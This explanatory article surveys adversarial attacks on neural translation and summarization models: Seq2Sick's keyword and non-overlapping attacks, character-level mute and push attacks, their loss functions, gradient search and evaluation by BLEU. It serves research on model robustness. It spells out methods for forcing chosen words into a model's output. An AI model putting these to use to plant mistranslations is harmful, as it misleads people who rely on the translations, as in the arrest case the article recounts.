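# Targeted keyword and non-overlapping attacks on neural machine translation and summarization

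## How translation models choose words, and what attackers asked of them

Targeted keyword attacks and non-overlapping attacks make a neural network produce a wrong translation or summary by editing its input text. A targeted keyword attack succeeds if every word on the attacker's list appears somewhere in the output. A non-overlapping attack succeeds if the new output differs from the original output at every position. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) proposed both attacks and tested them on summarization and translation models. At about the same time, *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) aimed to remove a single word from a translation or replace it with another.

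Targeted keyword and non-overlapping attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine learning model fail. Most earlier research on them dealt with image classifiers, which output one label from a fixed list. A translation model outputs a sentence, so an attacker can pursue a much wider range of goals, from any wrong translation to an exact sentence of the attacker's choosing. Which of these the attacker can achieve depends on how the model chooses its words.

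### One sentence through the model

Take the German sentence "Die Polizei hilft ihm heute" and its translation, "The police help him today". (The scores and probabilities below are invented for illustration.)

An encoder-decoder model, also called a sequence-to-sequence model, has two networks: an encoder that reads the source text and a decoder that writes the output one token at a time. A token is the unit the model works in, which can be a character, a word or a piece of a word. Google Research's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* mentions that using pieces of words helps with rare words. Suppose every word here is one token, so five tokens go in and five come out.

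The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) sets out the simplest version. The encoder first looks up an embedding for each German word, a vector of numbers that represents the word in all later arithmetic. It then goes through the sentence from left to right and updates a running vector, the hidden state, with each embedding:

$$h_t = \mathrm{RNN}(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

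Here $x_t$ is the embedding of the $t$-th word and RNN is a recurrent neural network, which applies the same calculation at every step. After "heute", the vector $h_5$ encodes all five words, and in this version it is the only information the decoder receives about the German sentence. Many models add attention, which also gives the decoder access to the state at each source word. The encoder and decoder networks can also be transformers, a newer architecture, or "anything else", according to *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022). The decoder still uses the encoder's output and its own output so far at each step.

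From these the decoder computes a raw score, the logit, for every word in the output vocabulary. The German-English model that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked had about 66,000 output words, which means about 66,000 logits at each position. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_t(y) = \frac{e^{z_t(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_t(y')}}$$

Say the decoder has written "The police", and the logits for the third position are 5 for "help", 4 for "aid" and 2 for "arrest". If the vocabulary held only these three words, their probabilities would be about 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035. Under greedy decoding, the model writes the word with the highest logit, "help", and then goes to the next position.

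An attacker who wants "arrest" in that position can't change the logits directly. They can only edit the German, and the edit has to close a gap of three points to "help" and two to "aid". "Arrest" only needs to score slightly higher than the other words. If it scores 4.1 and "help" scores 4.0, the model writes "arrest", and the reader can't see that the scores were close.

The word just written then becomes an input for the next one. In symbols, the probability of a whole output $Y$ given the source $X$ is

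$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

so a change at one position changes the conditions at all later positions. Suppose an edit makes "come" win the third position. A natural continuation is "to his aid today". The word "him" is gone although the attacker did nothing about "him", every position from the third onward differs from the original, and the translation is still fine. This helps an attacker who wants a lot of change. It is a nuisance for one who wants to alter a single word and leave the rest alone.

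### Greedy decoding and beam search

Greedy decoding can choose a first word that leads to a less probable sentence. Suppose the first word is "The" with probability 0.55 or "Police" with probability 0.45, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after "The" but 0.9 after "Police". Greedy decoding chooses "The" and ends with a sentence of probability 0.275, although the best sentence starting with "Police" has probability 0.405. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) calls this the garden-path problem, in which the decoder can't go back and correct an early choice.

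Beam search keeps several partial translations at each step instead of one, and drops the rest. With a beam width of two, both openings survive the first step, and the search ends up choosing "Police". Beam search is a heuristic, and it can occasionally produce a less probable sentence than greedy decoding would. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) calls it the most widely used approach, but notes that widening the beam beyond a certain point often makes translations worse.

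An attack's success rate against one kind of decoder may not hold for another. Ebrahimi and colleagues computed their gradients with greedy decoding, because correct gradients under beam search would require building the beam into the model, which takes more computation. They also used a greedy decoder as the victim in their tests of removing and replacing words. Deployed systems differed, and Facebook's *Transitioning entirely to neural machine translation* describes beam search as common practice in the field. A word that narrowly wins its position under greedy decoding may lose under beam search, which keeps rival translations that may score higher after a few more words.

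### There is no slightly different word

An attacker can change almost every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, and a person may not notice. Words, however, can't be changed by tiny amounts. The embedding of "hilft" is a point in space, and it is easy to calculate which direction to move it to raise the logit of "arrest". But a small step in that direction leads to a point that matches no German word, and the attacker has to submit German words. The nearest real word may be some distance away and mean something else.

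Editing letters doesn't avoid the problem. Changing "ihm" to "ihr" replaces one letter and turns "him" into "her". If the model then writes "The police help her today", it has translated the new sentence correctly, and the attack has failed. An adversarial example is valid only if the forced output is a mistranslation of the altered source, and checking the output for a particular word doesn't show whether it is. Cheng and colleagues see the discrete input and the vast number of possible outputs as a reason sequence models are intrinsically more robust than image classifiers.

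The early studies assumed white-box access so that they could search for edits. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) describes this as complete access to the model, including the ability to compute gradients with respect to its inputs. The attacker defines a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the goal. The gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each number in the input. Ebrahimi and colleagues needed one forward and one backward pass through the model to rank every possible single-character substitution. The ranking is an estimate because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and substituting a character changes the input by a larger amount.

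In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit text and read the output, which is normally all that commercial translation services allow. Belinkov and Bisk reported in 2018 that even random typos can damage translations. A white-box search is meant to approximate the worst that a given set of edits can do to a given model and sentence, so its success rate doesn't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

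### Six things to ask for

The table lists the goals roughly in order of how strict they are, using "The police help him today" as the original output. The last column gives the share of all possible outputs that would meet the bare goal, assuming five-word outputs and a vocabulary of 66,000 words.

| Goal | What the new output must do | An output that qualifies | Share of outputs that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
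| Untargeted attack | Differ in any way | The police help him now | All but one |
| Mute attack | Lose one chosen word, "help" | The police see him today | Over 99.99% |
| Non-overlapping attack | Differ at every position | An officer carried her home | Over 99.99% |
| Push attack | Have "arrest" in place of "help" | The police arrest him today | About 1 in 13,000 |
| Targeted keyword attack | Contain both "arrest" and "bomb" | Police arrest bomb suspect today | About 1 in 218 million |
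| Dictated sentence | Match the attacker's sentence exactly | The bank closes at noon | About 1 in 10^24 |

These shares measure how much the attacker specifies. They are not odds of success, because a decoder doesn't pick words at random. The mute and non-overlapping goals allow exactly the same number of outputs, but the non-overlapping goal is harder because the model gives the right word a much higher probability than the alternatives at five positions, and the attacker has to change the outcome at all five. The column also shows a jump in the middle of the table, because in the first three rows the attacker rejects something and the model chooses the replacement, while from the push attack onward the attacker chooses it.

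Cheng and colleagues left out untargeted attacks because the goal is too easy to meet, since the changed word might be only "the" or "a". Muting has more obvious uses. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest using it to hide sensitive information from a translator, or to corrupt the meaning by deleting a word such as "not" or "kidding". They also wanted the rest of the sentence to stay intact, a condition that the table omits and that makes the goal considerably harder.

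The non-overlapping goal has a wrinkle in its definition. Cheng and colleagues write that the new output should share no words with the old one. Their formula requires less. With $s_t$ for the original word at position $t$ and $z_t$ for the new logits, the condition is

$$s_t \neq \arg\max_y z_t^{(y)} \quad \text{for all } t = 1, \dots, M$$

where $M$ is the length of the output. "Today the police help him" passes. It has a different word from the original in each of the five positions, and it consists of the same five words. It is also the correct translation of "Heute hilft ihm die Polizei", a harmless reordering of the German.

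Cheng and colleagues illustrate the keyword goal with a hypothetical case close to the one in the table. In a German output about a policeman helping protesters to keep an assembly in order, replacing "hilft" (helps) with "verhaftet" (arrests) changes the meaning, so that he is arresting them. The attacker doesn't specify where the keywords should appear, but all of them must appear, so each added keyword makes the attack harder. The extreme case is requiring an exact sentence. If every possible output counts as a label, the attacker then needs one particular label out of an almost infinite number.

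### Measuring overlap with BLEU

Somebody still has to decide whether "the rest of the sentence" survived. The usual tool is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe as a measure of how close a machine translation is to one or more human ones. It takes the share of single words in the new text that also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares:

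$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

BP is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference and equals 1 when the lengths match. A repeated word counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so "the the the the the" would score one fifth on single words if the reference were "The police help him today".

"Today the police help him" scores about 0.71 against that same reference, ignoring capitals. All five words match, as do three of the four pairs, two of the three triples and one of the two runs of four. The product of these shares is 1/4, and its fourth root is about 0.71. "The police arrest him today" scores zero. Four of its five words and two of its four pairs match, but every run of three words in a five-word sentence includes the middle word, which has changed, so no triples match and the product is zero. Counting only words and pairs would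 give 0.63. Papineni and colleagues add up the matches over a whole test set before dividing, which makes such zeros much less of a problem than when scoring a single short sentence.

The attack studies use BLEU in two ways. They compare the model's output after the attack with a human translation, and a low score means that quality has fallen. Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared the new output with the model's original output, where a high score means that the attack left most of the sentence unchanged. BLEU measures only shared wording, so "Attack them" and "fish bicycle" both score zero against "good morning", although Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that the first is a much worse mistake.

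### The "good morning" arrest

That example comes from a real case. On 15 October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. He had posted a picture of himself with a bulldozer at a building site in the West Bank settlement of Beitar Illit, with a one-word Arabic caption meaning "good morning". Facebook automatically translated this as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, according to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017). Attackers had used bulldozers before, and no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. A police spokeswoman confirmed to Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, that officers had held the man on suspicion of incitement. They questioned him for several hours before realising the mistake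 and releasing him. The Guardian's *Facebook translates 'good morning' into 'attack them', leading to arrest* (2017) reported that Facebook apologised.

The caption was mistranslated by accident, without any tampering, and the cause is less certain than the attack literature suggests. Facebook had announced in August that neural networks now did all its translating (Meyer, 2017, *AI Techniques Now Power All Facebook Translations*), so the system probably belonged to the same broad family as the models that researchers attacked a year later. Ebrahimi and colleagues state that it mistook the word for another that differs by one character, and Magid likewise puts the two phrases one letter apart. Commenters on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) were less sure. One objected that a one-letter neighbour others had proposed means "slaughter", which fits "hurt" poorly. The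 same reader later favoured a different near-spelling, while another found a rare dictionary sense of the caption's own verb, "to attack by morning". If that sense was the cause, the system didn't misread a letter. The Facebook statement quoted in The Guardian admits an error but gives no cause.

Ebrahimi and colleagues open their paper with the arrest and use it to argue for attacks with specific goals. Wallace and colleagues also cite it, alongside a case in which Google translated "sad" as "happy" in a sentence about Hong Kong becoming part of China. The arrest is strong evidence of the stakes, because one wrong phrase that nobody checked put a man in custody, but it is not evidence that anyone could have produced the phrase on purpose. The man wrote the caption himself, so an attacker seeking the same result would have needed a way to alter it before it reached the translator.

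## Character edits that remove or replace one word

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether changing a few letters in a German, French or Czech sentence could remove a chosen word from its English translation or replace it with another. In one example, a German sentence says that a woman named Auguste came to a medical institution in Frankfurt in 1901. Their model translated the name as "Augustine". When they inserted two letters into the German name to make it "Afuiguste", the model wrote "Rutgers" instead, and the rest of the translation stayed the same.

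These models take letters as input and output whole words. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every short run of letters, computes a vector from each source word's spelling. A recurrent encoder-decoder with attention uses these vectors in place of ordinary word embeddings. The models therefore compute a separate vector for each misspelling, instead of using a single "unknown" vector for all of them as a model that looks up whole words does, and that vector may resemble the one for an unrelated word. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) reports this in a news classifier that reads words the same way. Changing "Alps" to "llps" made "lips" and "laps" the closest words, and changing "local" to "loral" made "moral" the closest.

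Researchers already knew that such models handle misspellings badly. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested a German-English model of this type on transcripts of TED talks. Its BLEU score (from 0 to 100) was 34.79 on clean text, 9.25 after they swapped two neighbouring letters in every word of four letters or more, and 6.40 after they added one keyboard typo per word. Real human misspellings, available for about 40% of the words, lowered it to 14.02. Such errors also lowered Google Translate's score from 38.7 to 18.6, and correcting the text beforehand with Google's spell checker recovered only 6.4 points. These edits required no gradients, but they gave no control over what the model wrote instead.

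### Estimating what an edit will do

An attacker who wants a chosen effect from a few edits has to find the right ones among thousands. Ebrahimi and colleagues' method starts from the network's input, where each letter is a one-hot vector, a list with one slot per character of the alphabet. The letter's own slot holds 1 and the others hold 0. Changing the "f" in "hilft" to "g" lowers the "f" slot by 1 and raises the "g" slot by 1.

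The attacker also needs a loss $J$ to increase. Suppose the aim is to get rid of "help" in "The police help him today", and $J$ is the negative logarithm of the probability of "help". In the invented example from the previous section this probability was 0.705, so $J$ is 0.35, and it grows as "help" becomes less likely. One backward pass through the network gives the derivative of $J$ for every slot at every position, including the slots that hold 0. For a flip from character $a$ to character $b$ at letter $j$ of word $i$, the estimated change is

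$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

If the derivative is 0.9 for "g" and 0.2 for "f", the estimated increase is 0.7. That would raise the loss to 1.05 and lower the probability of "help" to 0.35.

With an alphabet of 80 characters, the 23 letters of "Die Polizei hilft ihm heute" allow 1,817 flips. Calculating the exact loss for each takes 1,817 forward passes, while estimating the losses takes one forward pass, one backward pass and 1,817 subtractions.

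The same subtraction works for insertions, deletions and swaps, because each of them amounts to several flips. Inserting a letter moves the later letters of the word one place to the right, so each of those positions gets a new character, and the last letter moves into an empty position that held padding. Deleting a letter moves the later ones to the left. Swapping two neighbours flips both. Ebrahimi (2018) writes out the sums in a doctoral dissertation, and they all have the form

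$$\Delta J \approx \sum_{j'} \left( \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij'}^{(\text{new})}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij'}^{(\text{old})}} \right)$$

where $j'$ runs over the positions whose character changes. The table applies this to "hilft", again with invented derivatives.

| Edit | Result | Characters that change | Estimated change in $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip "f" to "g" | hilgt | f→g | 0.7 |
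| Swap "l" and "f" | hiflt | l→f, f→l | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Delete "l" | hift | l→f, f→t, t→padding | 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Insert "g" | hilgft | f→g, t→f, padding→t | 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.3 |

The insertion scores highest partly because its score is the sum of three differences. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried scaling each sum by the size of the edit, but this had little effect. In separate tests of untargeted attacks on German-English translation, they found that the search chose insertions most often, and they suggest that the extra flips explain this.

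Ebrahimi and colleagues tested such estimates on every word of the German test set. They applied the flip with the highest estimated rise in loss to each word and compared the estimate with the true rise. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.61. They conclude that the estimate is good enough for ranking edits.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test ranks whole sentences with a flip in every word, while an attacker has to rank single edits within one sentence. Both quantities are also sums over words, so they probably both grow with sentence length, which would raise the correlation even if the estimate were poor.

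The dissertation has a more direct comparison, although on a text classifier. Ebrahimi ran one search with gradient estimates and another that calculated the exact loss for every flip. Both fooled the classifier on every text in the sample. A single flip was enough for 59% of the texts with exact losses and for 34% with estimates. The search with estimates needed about one more flip on average, but it was about 90 times faster, which makes it practical to run.

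### Removing a word and pushing one in

For a mute attack, the loss to maximise is the one in the example, $J(x, y_t)$, where $x$ is the source and $y_t$ is the word to remove. A push attack maximises

$$-J(x, y_{t'})$$

where $y_{t'}$ is the replacement, which amounts to raising the replacement's probability. In the invented example, muting "help" is complete once any other word overtakes it. Pushing "arrest" is complete only when "arrest" has overtaken every other word, and it starts from a probability of 0.035.

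Neither loss includes the other words of the translation, so an edit that removes "help" by garbling the whole sentence can rank as high as one that removes only that word. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured the damage to the rest of the sentence afterwards.

One edit is often not enough, so Ebrahimi and colleagues combined several. For muting they used greedy search, which applies the edit with the highest estimate, reruns the model to get fresh derivatives, and repeats. Pushing is harder, so for that they used a beam search that kept the five most promising edited sentences at each step. This search runs over German sources and is separate from the beam search that a decoder may use to write English. The attack's search ranks each candidate by the true loss after the edits made so far plus the estimate for the next edit. *HotFlip* had instead added up the estimates for all the steps, which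 lets their errors accumulate. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that the newer score worked better.

Both searches could edit up to 20% of the characters in the text. This limit is generous because it applies to the whole sentence, so an attacker can use every edit on one word. One push attack had 16 edits available in a sentence of about 80 characters. The search turned "Wettbewerb" (competition) into "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which is six characters longer. A German reader would see that something is wrong and could recover the word only by guessing from the context.

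Ebrahimi and colleagues also allowed a change only if the new string was not in the vocabulary. Changing "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), for example, would make "nude" a reasonable translation, so the attack would not reveal an error by the model. The rule also excludes the change from "ihm" to "ihr" in the previous section.

This filter is sensible and takes little compute, but it misses some cases. A vocabulary drawn from around 210,000 sentence pairs will lack many German words, especially compounds, so an edit can still produce a real word with a different meaning. Names are also a problem, because a good translation of a source containing "Afuiguste" shouldn't contain "Augustine". The translation "Rutgers" is wrong in any case, but if the model had copied "Afuiguste", the attack would have removed its target word and the translation would have been correct.

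### Measuring success against a perfect attack

To judge whether the rest of the translation survived, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared each attack with an imaginary perfect one. For muting, the perfect output $T_p$ is the original output $T$ with a placeholder for "unknown" where the target word was. For pushing, it is $T$ with the new word in that place. An attack that produces the output $T_{adv}$ succeeds if

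$$\frac{\mathrm{BLEU}(T, T_{adv})}{\mathrm{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \geq \alpha$$

The threshold $\alpha$ sets how much damage to the rest of the translation is acceptable. The division corrects for the drop in BLEU that even a perfect attack causes by changing one word.

In the attack on "Wettbewerb", for example, the original output was "A war is no longer a competition between states, like it used to be", and the attacker wanted "throwaway" instead of "competition". Making only that change gives a BLEU of about 0.815 against the original, if punctuation marks count as words. The model wrote "throwaway" but also added "planet" after it and changed "like" to "as", which lowers the score to about 0.573. Dividing 0.573 by 0.815 gives the paper's reported ratio of 0.70. The attack would succeed with a threshold of 0.6 and fail with one of 0.8.

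Another push attack reached a ratio of 1.00. Two edits turned "Feministin" into "FbeminisMin", and the model replaced "feminist" with "ruin" and changed nothing else in its output. A mute attack on a swear word scored only 0.52. The original output ended by repeating "so damn" three times. After two edits to "verdammt", it ended with "so much of all, so much of all that need to be". The attack removed the swear word along with much of the surrounding text, and whether it counts as a success depends entirely on $\alpha$.

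As printed, the formula would count an attack that has no effect as a success at any threshold up to 1, because $T_{adv}$ is then identical to $T$ and the ratio is above 1. It needs a separate check that the old word has disappeared or the new one has appeared, which the definition omits. The ratio also compares the new output with the old one rather than with a correct translation, so preserving a bad translation counts as preserving the sentence.

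### Damage is easy and control is harder

Before trying to control the output, Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how much they could damage translations without a specific target. They changed every word once, choosing each edit either by gradients or at random. The left half of the table shows BLEU after flips, where lower means more damage. The right half shows the average number of characters changed in successful mute attacks.

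| Source language | BLEU, gradient-guided flips | BLEU, random flips | Characters per mute, gradient-guided | Characters per mute, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 4.27 | 6.98 | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| German | 4.50 | 6.87 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Czech | 4.31 | 6.09 | 1.5 | 5.3 |

The German model scored 31.81 BLEU on clean text, so a translation that scores 4.50 or 6.87 is useless. Random swaps hurt the German model slightly more than gradient-chosen swaps did, with a BLEU of 4.74 against 4.94. Knowing the model's parameters barely helps an attacker here, because a typo in every word breaks the translation no matter which letters change.

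In Ebrahimi's dissertation, random edits fooled a news classifier only 2.7% of the time but did far more damage to translation. Ebrahimi attributes the difference to the complexity of a translation compared with a single label. A translation model can go wrong at any word, so an attacker who will accept any error doesn't have to search for one. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore argue that untargeted damage is a poor test of an attack on a brittle system, and that attacks with a goal are a better test.

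For muting, the gradient-guided attack needed to change fewer than two characters on average, while random edits needed five to eight. These averages cover only attacks that removed the word, including those that garbled the rest of the sentence. The gradient-guided attack also had significantly higher success rates, which do take the rest of the sentence into account. It needed fewer runs of the model, about 1,900 for German compared with 7,800 for the random attack. If these are totals for the test set of roughly 1,100 sentences, as their size suggests, the attacks averaged about two and seven runs per sentence. The two attacks still took about equally long, because the backward passes and the sorting of derivatives used up the time saved.

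The random attacker is a weak baseline, however, because it picks one of the four kinds of edit at random and applies it blindly. A black-box attacker who can see the output could keep the edits that seem to help and drop the rest. The comparison shows that using gradients works better than blind guessing, but not how much better it would work than a careful search without them.

The choice of target word matters a great deal in push attacks, because most words in a 66,000-word vocabulary have no realistic chance of working as targets. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore choose targets from the model's own ranking. The $n$-th most likely target is the word the model ranks $n$-th at the position in question. In the invented example, the second most likely target is "aid" and the third is "arrest".

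Pushing succeeded far less often than muting, even with the second most likely word. For the 100th most likely word, the success rate was less than a tenth of the rate for the second. The study plots success rates against $\alpha$ without listing the values, but the rate for the 100th word must have been below 10%. *HotFlip*-style gradients succeeded more often than random edits at pushing the second most likely word. The steep drop in success for less likely words may not hold for other models or search methods.

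An attacker who wants a particular word is less likely to succeed than these tests suggest. The 100th most likely word is still in the top 0.2% of the vocabulary, and a word that would get someone arrested may rank much lower. The second most likely word may also be a synonym. Replacing "help" with "aid" would count as a success but mislead nobody. Second choices can also be badly wrong, as when "ruin" replaced "feminist", but the study doesn't report how often they were.

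Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of gradient-guided and other misspellings, which raised German BLEU under an untargeted attack from 5.50 to 25.06 with almost no loss on clean text. They did not test whether this training made muting or pushing harder.

### How far the results carry

The models in these experiments were small and often made mistakes even without an attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained them on between 122,000 and 235,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. The models' BLEU scores were competitive with entries in a translation contest that used the same data, but the examples contain striking errors. In the sentence about Auguste, the unattacked model gave the year as 1931 and translated Frankfurt as France. In another sentence, it translated "Geigenbauer" (violin maker) as "wizard maker". The edits to that sentence changed "therapist" to "psychopath"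 in the translation, as the attacker wanted, but also changed "wizard maker" to "brick maker".

An attack may more easily change the words a model outputs when the model has such low confidence in them. The mute and push tests also used greedy decoding, which may have made the attacks easier than they would be against beam search.

Translation models have since become much better at handling typos. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) compared a conventional German-English model with larger ones, using COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. On clean text the models scored within 1.5 points of each other. After swapping letters in a growing share of the words, Peters and Martins estimated that a swap in every word would lower the conventional model's score by about 66 points, that of the multilingual model NLLB by about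 18 and that of GPT-3.5 by about 4. These typos were random, and a model could handle nearly all random typos but still fail on the few edits that a gradient search would pick out.

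## Seq2Sick: how the search for input words works

Seq2Sick, by Cheng and colleagues, replaces whole words in the source text with other words from the model's vocabulary, whereas the character attacks of Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only strings outside the vocabulary. Seq2Sick considers all positions at once. At each step, it computes a loss from the decoder's logits, uses the gradient to move the embeddings of the source words, and replaces each moved embedding with that of the nearest real word. Most earlier attacks on text searched for the best position and replacement one edit at a time, which takes longer as the input grows.

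### Changing every position

For the non-overlapping attack, the loss compares the logit of each original word with the highest logit among the other words at the same position:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{M} \max\left\{-\epsilon,\; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{y \neq s_t} z_t^{(y)}\right\}$$

As before, $s_t$ is the original word at position $t$, $z_t$ contains the new logits and $M$ is the length of the original output. The difference at a position is positive if the original word still has the highest logit there, and negative if another word has a higher one. The margin $\epsilon \ge 0$ limits how much one position can lower the total.

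In the earlier example, "The police help him today", the five differences after some edits to the German might be 1.5, −0.2, −2.0, 0.6 and −0.4. (The logits, gaps, embeddings and gradients in this section's examples are invented.) "The" and "him" still have the highest logits at their positions, so the attack has not succeeded yet. With a margin of 1, the −2.0 counts as −1, and the loss is 1.5 − 0.2 − 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.5. Without the margin, lowering the difference for "help" further would reduce the loss as much as lowering the difference for "The" by the same amount, although "help" has already been replaced. A term at its limit has a gradient of zero, so the search works only on the other positions.

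A low total doesn't guarantee success, so the attacker has to check every position. For example, four differences of −1 and one of 0.5 add up to −3.5, but one original word is still in place. Cheng and colleagues note that a larger margin gives more confident outputs and a higher success rate but takes more iterations. The margin may also help when the model uses beam search, which makes a narrow lead less reliable. Cheng and colleagues used a beam of five for their summarization model.

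### Two keywords at one position

Seq2Sick's keyword loss comes from Show-and-Fool, an attack on image captioning by a group that included four of Seq2Sick's five authors. Show-and-Fool, described in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), alters images to make a captioning model include chosen words in its caption. The captioning model's decoder writes one word at a time, as translation and summarization decoders do, so the same loss works for all three tasks.

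For each keyword $k$ and output position $t$, the attacker calculates how far the keyword's logit is below the highest other logit:

$$\mathrm{gap}_t(k) = \max_{y \neq k} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k)}$$

A negative gap means that the keyword leads. The loss takes the smallest gap for each keyword and adds these up:

$$L = \sum_{k \in K} \min_{t} \, \max\{-\epsilon,\, \mathrm{gap}_t(k)\}$$

The minimum means that a keyword can appear anywhere, and the search works on whichever position is currently the most promising.

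Suppose a model translates "Polizei hilft ihm" as "Police help him", and the attacker wants both "arrest" and "bomb" in the output. The gaps are:

| Keyword | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrest | 3.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| bomb | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Both keywords have their smallest gap at position 2, so the loss is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. This sum makes the attack look closer to success than it is, because the model can write only one word there. Chen and colleagues call this problem keyword collision. In their example, "dog" and "cat" are the two most likely second words of a caption, which can start with "A dog" or "A cat" but not both.

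The search can get stuck at this collision. Once "arrest" and "bomb" have the two highest logits at position 2, raising the logit for "bomb" by 0.1 lowers the gap for "bomb" by 0.1 and raises the gap for "arrest" by the same amount. The sum of the two gaps stays at zero as long as the higher logit's lead is within the margin.

Both attacks therefore use a mask. Once a keyword leads at a position, the mask replaces the other keywords' gaps at that position with a very large number, so their minimum comes from another position. If an edit raises the logit of "bomb" at position 2 by 0.5 and changes nothing else, "bomb" leads "help" there by 0.2, and the smallest remaining gap for "arrest" is 2.0, at position 3.

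It would be easier to put "arrest" in second place and "bomb" in third, because the original gaps for that arrangement add up to only 1.6, compared with 2.3 for this one. But "bomb" starts with the smaller gap at position 2, so it will probably get there first, and the mask then keeps "arrest" out.

### A flaw in the printed mask

Show-and-Fool's mask exempts a keyword from its own block. In the formula for keyword $k$, the mask applies at position $t$ only if the leading word there is a *different* keyword. The formula that Cheng and colleagues print applies it if the leading word is *any* keyword:

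$$m_t(x) = \begin{cases} +\infty & \text{if } \arg\max_i z_t^{(i)} \in K \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

So when "bomb" takes position 2, its own gap there also becomes infinite. The table shows the loss at three stages of the example, with a margin of 1 and all other gaps held fixed.

| Stage | No mask | Show-and-Fool mask | Seq2Sick mask as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither keyword leads anywhere | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
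| "bomb" leads at position 2 by 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| "arrest" also leads at position 3 by 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 5.6 |

With the mask as printed, the loss is highest when the attack has succeeded. The mask then excludes both keywords from the positions they hold, so the loss uses their gaps at position 1, which are 3.1 and 2.5. If keywords occupied every position, the loss would be infinite.

The formula is probably a slip in notation. Cheng and colleagues write that the mask is for placing the "remaining keywords", which is how Show-and-Fool's version works. A program that used the formula as written could avoid the situation in the last row of the table by stopping as soon as all the keywords appear. It would still have the problem in the middle row, where the search tries to place "bomb" a second time and has no reason to keep it at position 2.

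### Running the decoder again

The example also keeps the gaps at position 3 the same when the word at position 2 changes. In a real decoder, the gap of 2.0 for "arrest" applies only after "Police help", and it might be 0.5 or 6 after "Police bomb".

An attacker who wants one exact sentence can feed the decoder that sentence's words while calculating the loss, but in a keyword attack the attacker doesn't know the rest of the sentence. In their attack on image captioning, Chen and colleagues first give the decoder the original caption. They minimise the loss for a set number of steps, run the model on the altered image to get a new caption, feed that caption to the decoder, and repeat. The keywords should gradually appear in the captions. Seq2Sick also has to run the decoder again for each new source text.

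Rerunning the decoder keeps the logits up to date, but the gradient still doesn't account for changes in which words the decoder picks. Picking the word with the highest logit is a discrete choice, and the backward pass treats the words already picked as fixed. The gradient shows how an edit affects "arrest" after "Police bomb", but not that the same edit might make the decoder replace "bomb" with another word, which would change every later logit. A step that the gradient favors may therefore turn out to hurt the attack when the decoder runs again.

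### From embeddings back to words

Show-and-Fool could adjust pixels by tiny amounts, but Seq2Sick has to end up with real words. Cheng and colleagues write $\delta_i$ for the change to the embedding $x_i$ of source word $i$, and minimise

$$L(X+\delta) + \lambda_1 \sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i d_i$$

on the condition that every $x_i + \delta_i$ is the embedding of a real word. Here $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the ordinary length of a vector, and $d_i$ is the distance from $x_i + \delta_i$ to the nearest real word's embedding. The two weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the penalties count relative to the attack loss. Cheng and colleagues set both to 1 in their keyword experiments.

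The simplest way to handle the condition is to find the best vectors anywhere in the space and then round each to the nearest word. Cheng and colleagues tried this with keyword attacks on 100 sentences from Gigaword, a set of news texts, and all 100 attacks failed. They explain that the nearest word can be far away in a space with many dimensions. If a vector differs from a word's vector by 0.1 in every coordinate, the distance between them is 0.14 in two dimensions and 1.73 in 300, the size of the embeddings in one of their models. Rounding can then change the input so much that the loss is no longer low.

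Projected gradient descent instead rounds after every step. The search therefore computes each new gradient on a sentence the attacker could submit, and it can correct for the effect of the previous rounding.

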